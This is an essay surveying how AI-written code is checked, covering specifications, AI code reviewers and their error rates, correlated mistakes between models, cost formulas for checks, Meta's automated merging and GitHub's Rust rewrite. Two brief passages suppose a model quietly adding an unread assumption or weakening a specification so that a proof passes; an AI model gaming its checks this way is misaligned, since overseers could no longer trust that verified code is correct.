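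This argument compares writing a specification with writing a proof, but someone deciding what to read needs to compare the specification with the code. For finding the largest number in a list, the specification is much better to read. It fits on one line, and it stays the same if a model replaces the simple loop with something faster and more complicated. But Expecto's specification for deciding whether two squares overlap contains eight definitions, one of which counts how many times a ray crosses the edges of a polygon. Checking it is probably about as hard as checking a program that solves the problem, and both require some geometry.

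Tolmach and Klaus think choosing the properties, the model of the system and the assumptions is now the hard part. They give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide what "correct" means. It could mean that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled part can't block the others. Someone also has to decide whether the machine can run out of memory, and which operations can be interrupted halfway. A proof can be valid under one set of answers and useless under another, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the number of decisions.

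A model may also specify a familiar system instead of the one it was given. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models in that test, specifications scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real code.

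These two views apply best to different kinds of software. Kleppmann's optimism suits programs with a short rule or an established standard, such as zlib, because most of the decisions are already written down. The queue has no such document, and a programmer who asks for "a fast queue" may not have thought about running out of memory. Shashank's method suggests that a model could ask the programmer a concrete question about each open decision, such as "What should happen if there is no memory left for a new item?", which the programmer can answer without reading Lean. The risk is that the model makes the decision itself by adding an assumption that the verifier accepts and nobody reads.

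## Review by another model

A second model can compare code with a specification in ordinary language, so it might detect that `week_total` wrongly includes refunds. The LeadDev survey that Kerner describes found that many teams already use models as reviewers, often without separating them from the model that wrote the code. But a model's review doesn't prove that the code is correct, and the reviewer may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it.

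### What the reviewer receives and returns

The simplest reviewers receive a pull request's title, description and diff (the added and removed lines). *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt of this kind. The model returns a list of comments, each with a file, a line number, a description of the fault and a severity, or an empty list if it finds nothing. A reviewer that sees only the diff often can't tell whether the rest of the program ever passes `largest` an empty list.

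Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave their reviewer the original bug report and the whole codebase with the change applied. It could open other files, run commands, and write and run its own tests. It had to return pass or fail. The prompt allowed a fail only for an unmet requirement or a functional fault that matters, so remarks about style or speed went into separate feedback that didn't affect the verdict.

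Some tools combine a model with ordinary software. According to InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), Alibaba's OpenCodeReview uses fixed steps to select the files, bundle them and match them with review rules before a model examines them. Another step filters the model's comments. According to *OpenCodeReview* (2026), it removes a comment only if the diff directly contradicts it. For example, it would delete a comment claiming that a new function never checks for an empty list if the diff contains that check. It would keep a warning that an existing caller passes bad data, because nothing in the diff can refute that.

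Pereira and colleagues used a second pass mainly to find more faults. They showed the model its own comments, asked what it had missed, and told it to remove only obvious false alarms. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of known faults found from 23.4% to 33.7% and slightly raised the share of useful comments.

### Checking code against written requirements

With most review prompts, the reviewer looks for bugs in general, such as crashes, security holes and unhandled cases. It can look for these without knowing what the program is for. A narrower task is to check the code against each written requirement.

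In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) tried this on a car's Wi-Fi security software. They split the work between two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.6. The first, ruleMiner, goes through the requirements sentence by sentence and keeps only binding statements that code could be shown to violate. For example, it would keep "passwords shall have at least twelve characters" but not "passwords shall be strong", unless the document defined "strong". It lists unclear and contradictory statements separately for people to resolve. Because ruleMiner's output varied between runs even at temperature zero, the researchers ran it up to three times and merged the results.

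The second agent, codeAuditor, turns each rule into specific things to check, such as a minimum length or the event that should trigger an action. It then looks for evidence in the source code and configuration files. It can't pass a rule just because a function's name suggests that the code follows it. To report a violation of a prohibition, the agent has to find a way for the program to do what the rule forbids.

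The requirements had more problems than the code. The wider analysis found 75 issues in 222 items. One passage set password rules and then gave an example that broke them, and nobody noticed for more than a year. In the Wi-Fi code, which had already passed its tests, codeAuditor returned eight findings of "Fail" or "Unknown". One was a high-priority bug, which the developers fixed.

Zhou and colleagues found no false alarms among the findings they inspected by hand, but they didn't measure how many faults or requirements the agents missed. A requirement that ruleMiner omits is especially easy to miss, because codeAuditor never looks for it. A person could reduce this risk by comparing the list of rules with the original document, which requires no knowledge of the code.

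In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, Li and Song (2026) borrowed the structure of formal verification but had a model do the reasoning. Their system, NLForge, starts with the functions that call no others. For each one, the model writes a contract in ordinary language, stating what callers must guarantee and what the function does to memory. For `largest`, the contract might be "`a` must point to at least `n` integers, and `n` must be at least 1". When NLForge reaches a function that calls `largest`, the model receives this contract instead of the code and checks whether the caller satisfies it. The fuzzing function `entry` doesn't satisfy it because it may pass an empty list.

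Li and Song tested NLForge on C programs from a verification competition. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gave the right answer for 2,428 of 2,786 cases. The paper classes the 358 errors as 354 false positives and 4 false negatives, but it defines a positive as a program that has the safety property and then discusses positives as bugs. The figures probably count bugs as positives, because the scoring penalises false negatives most heavily, and passing a faulty program is the worst mistake a verifier can make. If so, Sonnet missed 4 faulty programs and raised false alarms on 23% of the safe ones. If the figures instead follow the paper's definition, it passed 354 faulty programs.

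CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no errors on the same cases but gave no answer for 247 of them. NLForge's function-by-function approach didn't always help. On programs with linked lists and similar structures, Sonnet gave 206 false positives with this approach and 110 when it was shown all the code at once.

NLForge derives its contracts from the code, so it checks for memory and arithmetic faults and would miss the refunds. A team could write contracts from its requirements instead, but Li and Song didn't test that.

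### How many faults reviewers find

Shen and colleagues chose 90 hard cases, each a change that an agent had written to fix a reported bug in Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the benchmark's own tests. According to stronger tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude models reviewed every change at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering.

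| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% |

Even the best reviewer therefore accepted almost half of the wrong changes. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, review by Opus at high effort would reduce the share of wrong changes among accepted ones from 16.7% to 8.8%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it would still not be safe to use the accepted code without reading it. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses this kind of review to decide which code to accept, so they had little incentive to understate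 how well it works.

The reviewers may have been better than the table suggests. A model that examined the labels judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the bug report didn't require the behaviour the failing test checked, and that it clearly did for only 6. Accepting some of the other 49 may have been reasonable, and a person with only the bug report might have done the same.

Pereira and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a bug into a real Python project. The projects had merged them, so their own checks had not stopped the bugs. The best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with the second pass, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. None of the GPT reviewers could run code, and newer models with more tools might find more. Some of the bugs may also have been in the models' training data.

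The false-alarm rates in this benchmark are much less certain. Three models judged whether each comment was useful, and their estimates of the share of useful comments from GPT-5-mini after the second pass ranged from 41.7% to 97.5%. Human experts also disagreed about many of the comments they labelled. Usefulness is also a poor guide to detection, since the judges on average rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful.

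*OpenCodeReview* shows the trade-off more clearly by comparing Alibaba's tool with Claude Code. Alibaba's tool found 12–20% of the known issues, and 25–38% of its comments matched one. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max found 23–29%, but only 7–8% of its comments matched. A reader would go through about 13 of Claude Code's comments for each match, compared with three or four from Alibaba's tool. Some unmatched comments may still have been right, because no benchmark lists every fault in real code.

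On other benchmarks, reviewers reject too much correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware modules. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models frequently judged that correct code failed its requirements. The faults in the hardware modules were probably easier to spot than those in changes that had already passed tests. Shen and colleagues' strict rule about when to fail a change probably helped keep false alarms down in their study. A team can't assume that error rates from one benchmark will apply to its own code.

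### Why two checks can miss the same faults

Suppose a program has 100 faults, and the author's own checks miss 20 of them. The number that escape both the author and a reviewer is

100 × *P*(author misses) × *P*(reviewer misses, given that the author missed).

Suppose a program has 100 faults and the model that wrote it misses 20 of them. If the reviewing model misses 20% of faults regardless of what the author missed, 4 of those 20 escape. If it misses 60% of the faults that got past the author, 12 escape. The reviewer's overall miss rate can be 20% in both cases, because in the second it might miss only 8 of the 80 faults that the author caught. A team that knows only the overall miss rate could expect 4 faults to escape and get 12.

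Researchers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the finished system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence system, without communicating. On a million random tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

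In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They used the same specification with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. On a million random inputs, there were 429 cases in which at least two programs failed on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages by agents from different companies often failed on exactly the same inputs.

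Many of these failures came from the same geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, but a circle of radius 1 can contain them. A reviewer that made the same mistake would approve the code.

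A second version can still be useful when failures are correlated. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one very faulty program accounts for more than half of the original average, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. Voting helps much less when two of the three share a mistake.

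Models also make the same mistakes as each other outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so these figures may overstate how often models make the same mistakes in code.

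A model's preference for its own code seems to matter less than the mistakes that author and reviewer share. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of Claude's preference was for code with documentation, and no preference was significant once the researchers had standardised the style. DeepSeek preferred the other model's code in every pairing. An older study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), found that GPT-4 overrated its own code only negligibly. Hiding the author's name or standardising the style would therefore do little about shared mistakes.

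### Making the reviewer more independent

Companies that sell review tools often recommend a separate reviewer. In *AI monocultures*, Friedman, who runs the code review vendor Qodo, compares a team that writes and reviews code with one model to a field planted with one crop, which a single disease can wipe out. Friedman also points to finance, where the person who starts a payment is not allowed to approve it. Qodo's *Why AI Self-Review Fails* counts any close connection between writing and reviewing in one vendor's products as self-review, which favours outside suppliers. But Friedman concedes that changing vendors may not help if the models learned from the same data, and Ron and colleagues' results support that caution.

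*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested review by another model on 116 competition problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to return a finished program, either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
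|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

These figures give the conditional miss rates needed for the calculation above. Using a different model as the reviewer appeared to help with Codex's programs but not with Claude's. Of Codex's 33 wrong programs, Claude failed to repair 7 (21%) and Codex itself failed to repair 12 (36%). Of Claude's 10 wrong programs, each model failed to repair 7. Codex also broke 13 correct programs.

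The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a different model from the writer. Claude may even have been solving the problems again rather than reviewing Codex's programs, since after its review they were about as good as Claude's own first drafts. The damage Codex did also depends on the set-up, because a reviewer that only comments can't break a program unless someone acts on a bad comment.

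A team can also keep the same model but start a new session so the reviewer doesn't see the author's reasoning. This should stop the author's explanation from persuading the reviewer, but it doesn't change what the model knows. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 changes a second time, it gave the same verdict on all 20. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as about 16%. Individual comments vary more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, meaning about half of the findings from either review appeared in both. Another review may therefore find new faults without changing many verdicts.

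A new session also can't remove what a model remembers from training. Opus seemed to know many of Django's official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the lines they changed, excluding lines it could have copied from the bug report. Reviews that drew on such memories accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% for the other reviews. Shen and colleagues caution that harder changes might explain the difference. The difference still suggests that recognising a problem doesn't make a model better at checking a particular solution to it.

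Asking the reviewer for a test that fails may help more than asking whether the code is right. If a reviewer claims that `largest` crashes on an empty list, anyone can run the test and see. Running the test usually exposes a false claim about a crash, but a test with the wrong expected answer can fail on correct code, so someone has to check the answer. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models write better tests before seeing faulty code, which suggests hiding the code while the reviewer works out what the answers should be. Shen and colleagues' reviewers were free to write tests, but they typically ran only one or two and still accepted many wrong changes. Neither result shows how much requiring a failing test would improve review.

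The best evidence for independence comes from tools whose verdict doesn't depend on a model's judgement. CPAchecker gave no wrong answers in Li and Song's comparison, and a compiler rejects a type error however convincing the author's explanation is. These tools can't interpret the sentence about refunds, but a model can turn it into a test or a postcondition for a tool to check the code against. The model then no longer decides whether the code passes, although it can still misread the sentence. A person can check for that mistake by reading a single line, such as a test in which sales of 50 and 30 and a refund of 20 must give a total of 80.

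## What the checks cost and how to combine them

If a team ran every available check on every change, some checks would take more time and money than their findings are worth. Checks use model tokens and machine time, and they keep people waiting. Someone has to investigate each false alarm. Tests and proofs also need specifications, which people have to write, read and update as the program changes.

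### What teams pay

Token prices are the easiest cost to find. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents examine a pull request, at an average of $15–25 per review. *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request*, by Codacy, which sells code-checking tools, puts a run of Cursor's Bugbot at $1–1.50. These prices don't show which tool is better value, because the two may find different numbers of faults. The total also depends on how often the review runs. Anthropic's service can be set to review each pull request once or after every push (each upload of new commits), and reviewing five pushes would cost roughly $75–125.

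Machine time is harder to budget for. *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development* (Miller, 2026) describes how Miller's software tools company used AI tools to expand its tests until one product had 46 automated gates for each change and another had 32. The tests need real databases and message brokers, and they run on GitHub's machines. GitHub limits how many machines a project can use at once, so test runs are now the main bottleneck. A model writes a test once, but the test runs on every later change. If each of the 46 gates took ten minutes, a single change would use almost eight machine-hours.

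Miller now runs some tests locally when a change seems low-risk, and suggests choosing gates based on what each change affects. Studies of coding agents can leave these costs out. Microsoft's .NET team, for example, didn't count computing or test costs when it analysed its own use of an agent, though it called them "real costs".

Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average, which matters little if the author has other work to do. Waits for people are much longer, and Chen and Stratton found that they grew by about half after firms adopted agents. The blogger apenwarr claims that every layer of review makes delivery ten times slower. That figure is too neat to use in a calculation, but it is a useful warning against adding approvals one at a time without considering the total. People's attention is also limited, and Miller gets tired earlier in the day from switching between agents, reviewing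 their code and making decisions fast enough to keep them busy.

### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule is to add a check when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *f* × *h*.

On the left, *q* is the chance that a change still contains a defect after the earlier checks, *d* is the share of those defects that the new check finds, and *L* is the loss if a defect goes undetected. On the right, *c* is the cost of running the check on one change, *f* is the number of false alarms per change, and *h* is the cost of handling each one.

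Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of changes still contain a defect, the check finds 40% of these defects, and an escaped defect costs $2,000. The check costs $3 to run and raises 0.3 false alarms per change, which cost $25 each to handle. The benefit is 0.05 × 0.4 × $2,000 = $40 per change, and the cost is $3 + 0.3 × $25 = $10.50. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

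| Illustrative case | Benefit per change | Cost per change | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers above | $40 | $10.50 | Yes |
| An escaped defect costs only $200 | $4 | $10.50 | No |
| The check finds 10% of the remaining defects | $10 | $10.50 | No |
| The check costs $20 to run | $40 | $27.50 | Yes |
| The $20 check runs on five pushes and finds nothing more | $40 | $107.50 | No |

The third case could easily arise when a second model reviews the code, because correlated errors lower *d*.

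False alarms make up $7.50 of the original $10.50. Halving them would save the team $3.75, more than making the tool free would. Anthropic's documentation suggests reducing them by requiring the reviewing agents to cite a file and line for any claim about what the code does.

Teams usually know only one of the six quantities, *c*, with any confidence. They can record how long people spend on false alarms, but someone has to decide which alarms were false, and expert reviewers often disagree about that. Estimates of *q* and *d* come from particular projects and may not hold for another codebase or a newer model. For example, Shen and colleagues put *q* at about one in six for agents' changes to Django that had passed the ordinary tests, and their best reviewer caught 55% of the wrong ones.

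The loss *L* may be the hardest to estimate, because a few defects can account for most of it. Suppose one defect in a thousand costs $1 million and the rest cost $200 each. The average is about $1,200, but a team that looked at its last hundred defects would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones. If it saw none, it would estimate *L* at $200 and drop a check worth keeping.

It may therefore be easier to solve the rule for the break-even loss. With the original numbers, the check saves money on average whenever an escaped defect would cost more than $10.50 / (0.05 × 0.4) = $525. A team may not know its average loss, but it can often tell whether a mistake in its billing code or in an internal chart would cost more than $525.

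### Which check to run first

A change that fails one check goes back to the model, so the team doesn't pay for the later checks on that version. Suppose a scanner costs $0.10 and rejects 20% of changes, while a model's review costs $20 and rejects 30%. Running the scanner first costs an average of $0.10 + 0.8 × $20 = $16.10 per version. Running the review first costs $20 + 0.7 × $0.10 = $20.07. In general, if the order doesn't affect the share of changes each check rejects, the check with the lowest cost per rejection should go first.

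Compilers, type checkers, scanners and fast tests usually use the fewest resources for each piece of code they reject. A blog post from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, cites research in which automated structural and static analysis could detect about 20–25% of the hallucinations in AI-written code. That leaves most of them for later checks, but the analysis uses almost no resources.

Finster adds in *Is Code Review Dead?* that nobody should pay an agent to enforce a rule that an ordinary tool can enforce. This is good advice for formatting or banned functions, but Finster also argues that business logic belongs in tests and never in an agent's review. That goes too far, since the agents that Zhou and colleagues used found a high-priority bug in code that had already passed its tests. It would be better to let the agent look for such faults and then write a test for each one it finds,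 so that checking for the same fault again costs little.

Proof should come later and cover less of the code. A theorem rules out one kind of fault completely, so *d* is close to 1 for that kind and 0 for the others. Proofs can also take a lot of compute, and those in the Anthropic and Theorem project probably took millions of tokens per program. They make most sense for a small component where a fault would do serious harm, such as a parser that reads untrusted files or the code that calculates payments.

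Reading is the most expensive check for ordinary code. At $100 an hour and Depierre's maximum of 400 lines an hour, it costs 25 cents a line, or $100 for a 400-line change. If 5% of changes contain a defect and the reader finds half of them, reading saves money only where an escaped defect costs more than $4,000. A person should still read the specification, because it can be much shorter than the code and later checks can't be relied on to correct it. They should read it before the model writes anything, when fixing a mistake means changing a sentence.

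### Do schemes based on risk work?

JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (October 2026) calls the main problem "trust calibration", meaning directing review effort to the riskiest code without being able to ask its author which parts are uncertain. A model's code looks equally reliable throughout, so a careful reviewer has to read every line.

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) designed a three-level review tool with working programmers. The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, including diagrams and an explanation of the model's choices. The next level covers one file at a time, with a second model's warnings and a risk estimate for each file and line. The last level splits the change into chunks, the smallest sets of edits that can be applied together without breaking the build or the tests.

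The risk estimate treats lines that have rarely changed in the project's history as riskier to alter. That is reasonable for old code, but a file a model has just created has no history.

There is little evidence yet that the tool works, because nobody measured how many faults reviewers found with it. Seventeen programmers helped to identify the problems, and seven of them helped design the tool. The researchers also surveyed people who had watched an animated demonstration, and 63% of the 43 respondents expected to spend less effort on reviews. The 43 exclude 54 responses that the researchers discarded because they appeared to come from language models.

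In *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, an October article from O'Reilly, Eisele (2026) argues that people working with agents need to specify enough that correctness can be checked. Better specifications would reduce the amount of code people have to review, whereas the JetBrains scheme helps them decide where to look once the code is finished. Heander and colleagues' workshops give Eisele some support. The most common complaints were about broken code and code that didn't match the programmer's intent, and the researchers concluded that both problems were better handled during generation than in review.

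*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a layered scheme can work. It describes RADAR, a system that approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer. RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change and whether that source is eligible. It then applies simple fixed rules and a statistical model that scores the risk of a production incident. A language model reads the remaining changes and can approve one only if it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher and finds no sign of risk. Final automated checks run before the merge.

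How much checking Meta requires for a change depends heavily on who or what made it. If a conventional program with fixed rules made the edit, Meta can approve the program once and skip the language model's review of each change, much as programmers trust a compiler. Every change written by a language model goes through the checks. Agents work from prepared instructions for narrow jobs such as deleting unused code, and each set of instructions needs a clean 60-day record, including no production incidents. Agents using instructions with a strong record can merge changes whose risk scores are in the safest 50%. Other agent changes must be in the safest 20%, and human-written changes must be in the safest 5% by default.

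RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and these caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR deliberately takes the safer changes, so the comparison isn't like for like. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at

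(0.6 / 0.1) / (0.4 / 0.9) = 13.5

times the rate of the rest. A large gap would therefore appear even if the language model's review caught nothing. The results do show that Meta can identify a large group of changes that seldom need a person, which is what a team deciding where to spend its reading time wants to know.

Uber takes a less automatic approach. Its review tool estimates the impact of each change and encourages programmers to pay extra attention to risky ones, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

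### GitHub's Rust rewrite

In 2026, GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes this as a rewrite that nobody could have afforded before agents. Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

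The tokens cost about 15 cents a line, or about $120,000 for all 800,000 lines. Reading every line at 400 lines an hour would have taken one person 2,000 hours, about a year of work, and cost $200,000 at $100 an hour. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that teammates reviewed the work but no one read every line.

Small steps made this less risky. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the code went through 128 pull requests in about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review. Each pull request covered one component, and the team shipped 135 releases during that time. Users could therefore run into a faulty component while the change was still recent and small enough to trace. In the rule, gradual release lowers *L*, so a team can justify fewer checks on each change. The old program also served as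 a specification, though Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss its hidden behaviour.

The reported costs of such projects can be incomplete. In a critical blog post, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) notes that the $165,000 reported for the Bun port doesn't seem to include the machines that run Bun's tests. Lockwood also found that Bun's automated account had 1,277 open pull requests on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Reviewing all 2,475 once with AI would cost about $37,000–62,000 at Anthropic's average price, and someone would still have to decide which to merge.

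### When the specification changes

If the specification is the real source, a team that changes one requirement could have the model write the whole program again, just as programmers routinely recompile after changing their source code. But the model's new code may differ everywhere from the old code, so people and tools have to repeat all the checks they did on the old version.

Regenerating code can also introduce new defects. Suppose a program has 100 functions, and each newly written function has an independent 1% chance of a defect that gets past every check. Rewriting all 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of adding at least one such defect, compared with 1% for rewriting a single function. The old functions may have had defects too, but users will have found some of them and the team will have fixed those.

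Some checks are easier to reuse than others after code is rewritten. Tests that use only a function's inputs and outputs can run unchanged, and so can a scanner. Most of a reviewer's understanding of the old code no longer applies. A proof often breaks, because its invariants describe particular variables and loops. If a model replaced the loop in the Dafny function `Sum` with a single formula, the postcondition would stay the same, but the invariants about *i* would refer to a variable that no longer exists.

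Proof repair means adapting an old proof until the checker accepts it for the new code. An experiment by Dafny's developers gives a rough idea of how much of this a machine can do. They removed the annotations, such as invariants, from 326 Dafny programs, and the verifier still accepted 243. For the other 83, they had small models suggest annotations. Software tried each suggestion at every possible place and kept the first one that Dafny could prove. With the best small model, 50.6% of the 83 programs verified.

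This was easier than real repair in one way, because the code hadn't changed and a working proof was known to exist. But the model was tiny by current standards, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since written proofs for short programs in minutes. For small functions, writing a new proof may soon take as little effort as repairing the old one. Either way, the model must not be able to change the specification, or it could weaken the specification to make the proof work.

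A team can avoid most of this work by regenerating only the part that changed. Each function needs a contract (its precondition and postcondition), and callers may rely only on that contract. Suppose the team changes `largest` to return 0 for an empty list. The function still accepts every list it accepted before and gives the same answers for them, so proofs about its callers remain valid. If it instead had to return the position of the largest number, every caller would need checking again. Contracts seldom cover speed or memory use, so running the full test suite before a release is still worthwhile.

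### Generating the code once

For work that repeats many times, another option is to generate the code once and keep it. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, compare this with calling a model for every transaction. In their system, a model writes 20–50 lines of business logic inside a tested template. The result then goes through four checks:

1. Scanners look for security faults.
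2. A parser, type checker and style checker examine the code.
3. The code runs on test inputs in a sandbox.
4. Software compares its output with known correct answers.

If a check fails, the model is given the error and tries again. If the code passes all four checks, it then runs without a model deciding what to do next.

On 400 tasks that involve choosing a function and its inputs, generating the code took 9,600 tokens. Calling the model directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so the generated code used fewer tokens after about 17 transactions. For 16 of the tasks, the code passed the first three checks but gave wrong answers. The fourth check, which requires known answers, caught all 16 programs before they went into use.

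The figure of 17 leaves out human time. At the prices Trooskens and colleagues give, a direct model call costs about 2 cents, so a $100 hour of writing and checking the specification adds roughly 4,700 transactions to the break-even point. That is negligible for a business that processes a million transactions a month, but for a task that someone does twice a week, calling the model each time is cheaper.

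Some tasks can't be handled well by fixed code alone. On scanned invoices, code that used only text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. A version that called a model for the extraction, but kept everything else fixed, extracted 80.0%. When a program calls a model, changing the model can alter the program's results even if the code stays the same, so the team has to run the accuracy check again.

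*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) proposes a similar design, mainly to keep private data away from the model. It describes validated code as free of hallucinations, since any error is a programming error that people can find and fix. People can indeed find and fix such errors, which removes one of the main differences between models and compilers. But if the model misread a rule when it wrote the code, the program will apply the wrong rule to every transaction until somebody notices. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), which works out when a repeated task on a computer screen is worth turning into a program, counts the cost of failed attempts but assumes that the system detects failures. An undetected failure can cost far more than the tokens saved, so code that will run a million times is worth checking more thoroughly than code that will run once.
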